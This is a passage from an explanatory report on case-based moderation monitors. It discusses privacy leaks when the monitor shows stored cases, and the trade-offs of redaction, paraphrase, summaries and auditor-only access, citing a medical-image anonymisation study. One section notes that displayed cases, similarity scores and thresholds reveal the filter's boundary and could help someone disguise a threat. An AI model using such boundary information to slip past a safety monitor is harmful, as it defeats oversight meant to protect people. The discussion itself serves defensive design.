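A voting monitor that showed all its voters would probably leak more than these classifiers did. A stored case is its own nearest neighbour, so anyone who submitted an exact copy would normally see the case and its label. *SoK* (2023), a survey of privacy, fairness and interpretability, also describes explanations that display influential training records as highly vulnerable. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites studies in which other kinds of explanation helped outsiders reconstruct faces, infer people's race or gender, and copy a model.

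One defence is to add random noise, so that the output depends less on any single record. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that this can make explanations less faithful, and that the same input may get a different explanation each time. If an operator added noise only when choosing which cases to display, the resident might see cases that were not used in the vote. If it added noise before the vote, the cases shown could be the ones actually used, but the verdict would depend partly on chance.

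### Harmful material and the monitor's boundary

Displaying stored cases also repeats the material the monitor is meant to stop. A resident who only wanted to deliver a petition would have to read three threats to find out why the post was blocked. If a chatbot's filter displayed the nearest unsafe cases, the user would see other people's dangerous requests, possibly worded better than their own. Reviewers would see the most of this material. A moderator who read all 16 of CaseLaw's retrieved cases could face 17 disturbing posts instead of one. An operator could show labels and short descriptions first and let people choose whether to open the full text.

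The cases also indicate the boundary between posts the monitor flags and posts it allows. The boiler request gives the resident a useful hint about how to word a post, but someone else could use it to disguise a threat. Similarity scores and thresholds reveal even more, because they show how close a post came to a different verdict.

Operators cannot easily avoid this risk, because users need the same details to contest a verdict. They can limit how many explanations each account gets and give thresholds only to people who appeal. They can also publish the written rule, since people need to know it to follow it.

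### Changing or withholding the cases

The main remedies protect people in different ways, and each affects faithfulness differently.

| Remedy | What the user sees | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | the real case with some details removed | misleading if a removed detail made the cases similar |
| Paraphrase or synthetic case | new content with the same label | unfaithful if the monitor compared the original instead |
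| Summary | a description of the cited cases | can be accurate but incomplete, and the user cannot check it |
| Full access for auditors only | no cases | complete for the auditor, but no explanation for the user |

Evidence from medical images shows that it is hard to hide a person's identity without losing the explanation. In *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021) altered pictures of eyes in several ways. They used one neural network to test whether the patient was still recognisable and another to test whether signs of glaucoma, an eye disease, remained.

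| Version of the image | Patient recognised | F1 for glaucoma |
|---|---|---|
| original | 90.0% | 87.8% |
| lightest blur | 69.4% | 87.6% |
| heaviest blur | 19.4% | 32.5% |
| average of three patients | 7.1% | 61.5% |
| generated with a random patient's identity | 0.5% | 62.2% |
| average of six generated images, matched for glaucoma | 2.6% | 78.8% |

Blurring destroyed the signs of disease before it fully hid the patient. The generated images hid the original patient, but 75% of the time the network recognised the person whose identity replaced theirs. Averaging six of them reduced this to 14%. *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* (Montenegro and Cardoso, 2023) later proposed using invented identities instead.

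Even the best substitute for a real case may not explain the original verdict. Montenegro and colleagues point out that an altered image can keep its classification but lose some features relevant to the diagnosis. Similarly, a synthetic threat could still deserve the label "unsafe" but lack whatever made the real case similar to the new post.

Redacting a single detail can hide why a stored case matched. Suppose a stored case labelled unsafe reads, "Late-night chat with the man at 9 Mill Street, who's in?" Its similarity to the resident's post is .88, above its threshold of .85, mainly because both posts name Mill Street. To protect the man, the operator replaces his address with "[address removed]" before showing the case to the resident. The resident would probably conclude that the posts matched because both suggest a visit at night. The redaction has hidden the detail that gave the case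 its vote, and with it the resident's best objection, that naming the same street does not make two posts alike.

The operator can check for this by comparing the redacted version with the new post. If the similarity falls to .79, the case counted in the vote only because of the address, and the operator should tell the resident that a hidden detail affected the match.

It may be better to redact or paraphrase cases before adding them to the library. The monitor would then base its verdicts on the same case text that users see, and the operator would store less personal data. But verdicts might become less accurate, and moderators would have to check that each label and threshold still suited the altered text.

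Summaries reveal less about individuals, but Lu and colleagues warn that a purely abstract summary may omit the words that determine how serious a risk is. "Posts about confronting a landlord", for example, could describe either threats or complaints. CaseLaw's operator could instead show the fields the system compares, without verbatim quotations or personal details. This explanation would be accurate but partial.

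If only auditors have full access, they can check the complete explanation, but they may never examine the resident's verdict. During an appeal, an independent reviewer could read the full cases and check whether the redactions hid anything important.

Full access also creates another place from which data could leak. For agent memories that hold real users' data, Wang and colleagues recommend redaction, access controls, audit logs and a way to delete records. A case library needs the same protections, but deleting a case can prevent an auditor from replaying the verdicts it influenced. If the operator kept only the case's label, similarity scores and votes, an auditor could recount the votes but could not judge whether the label was right.
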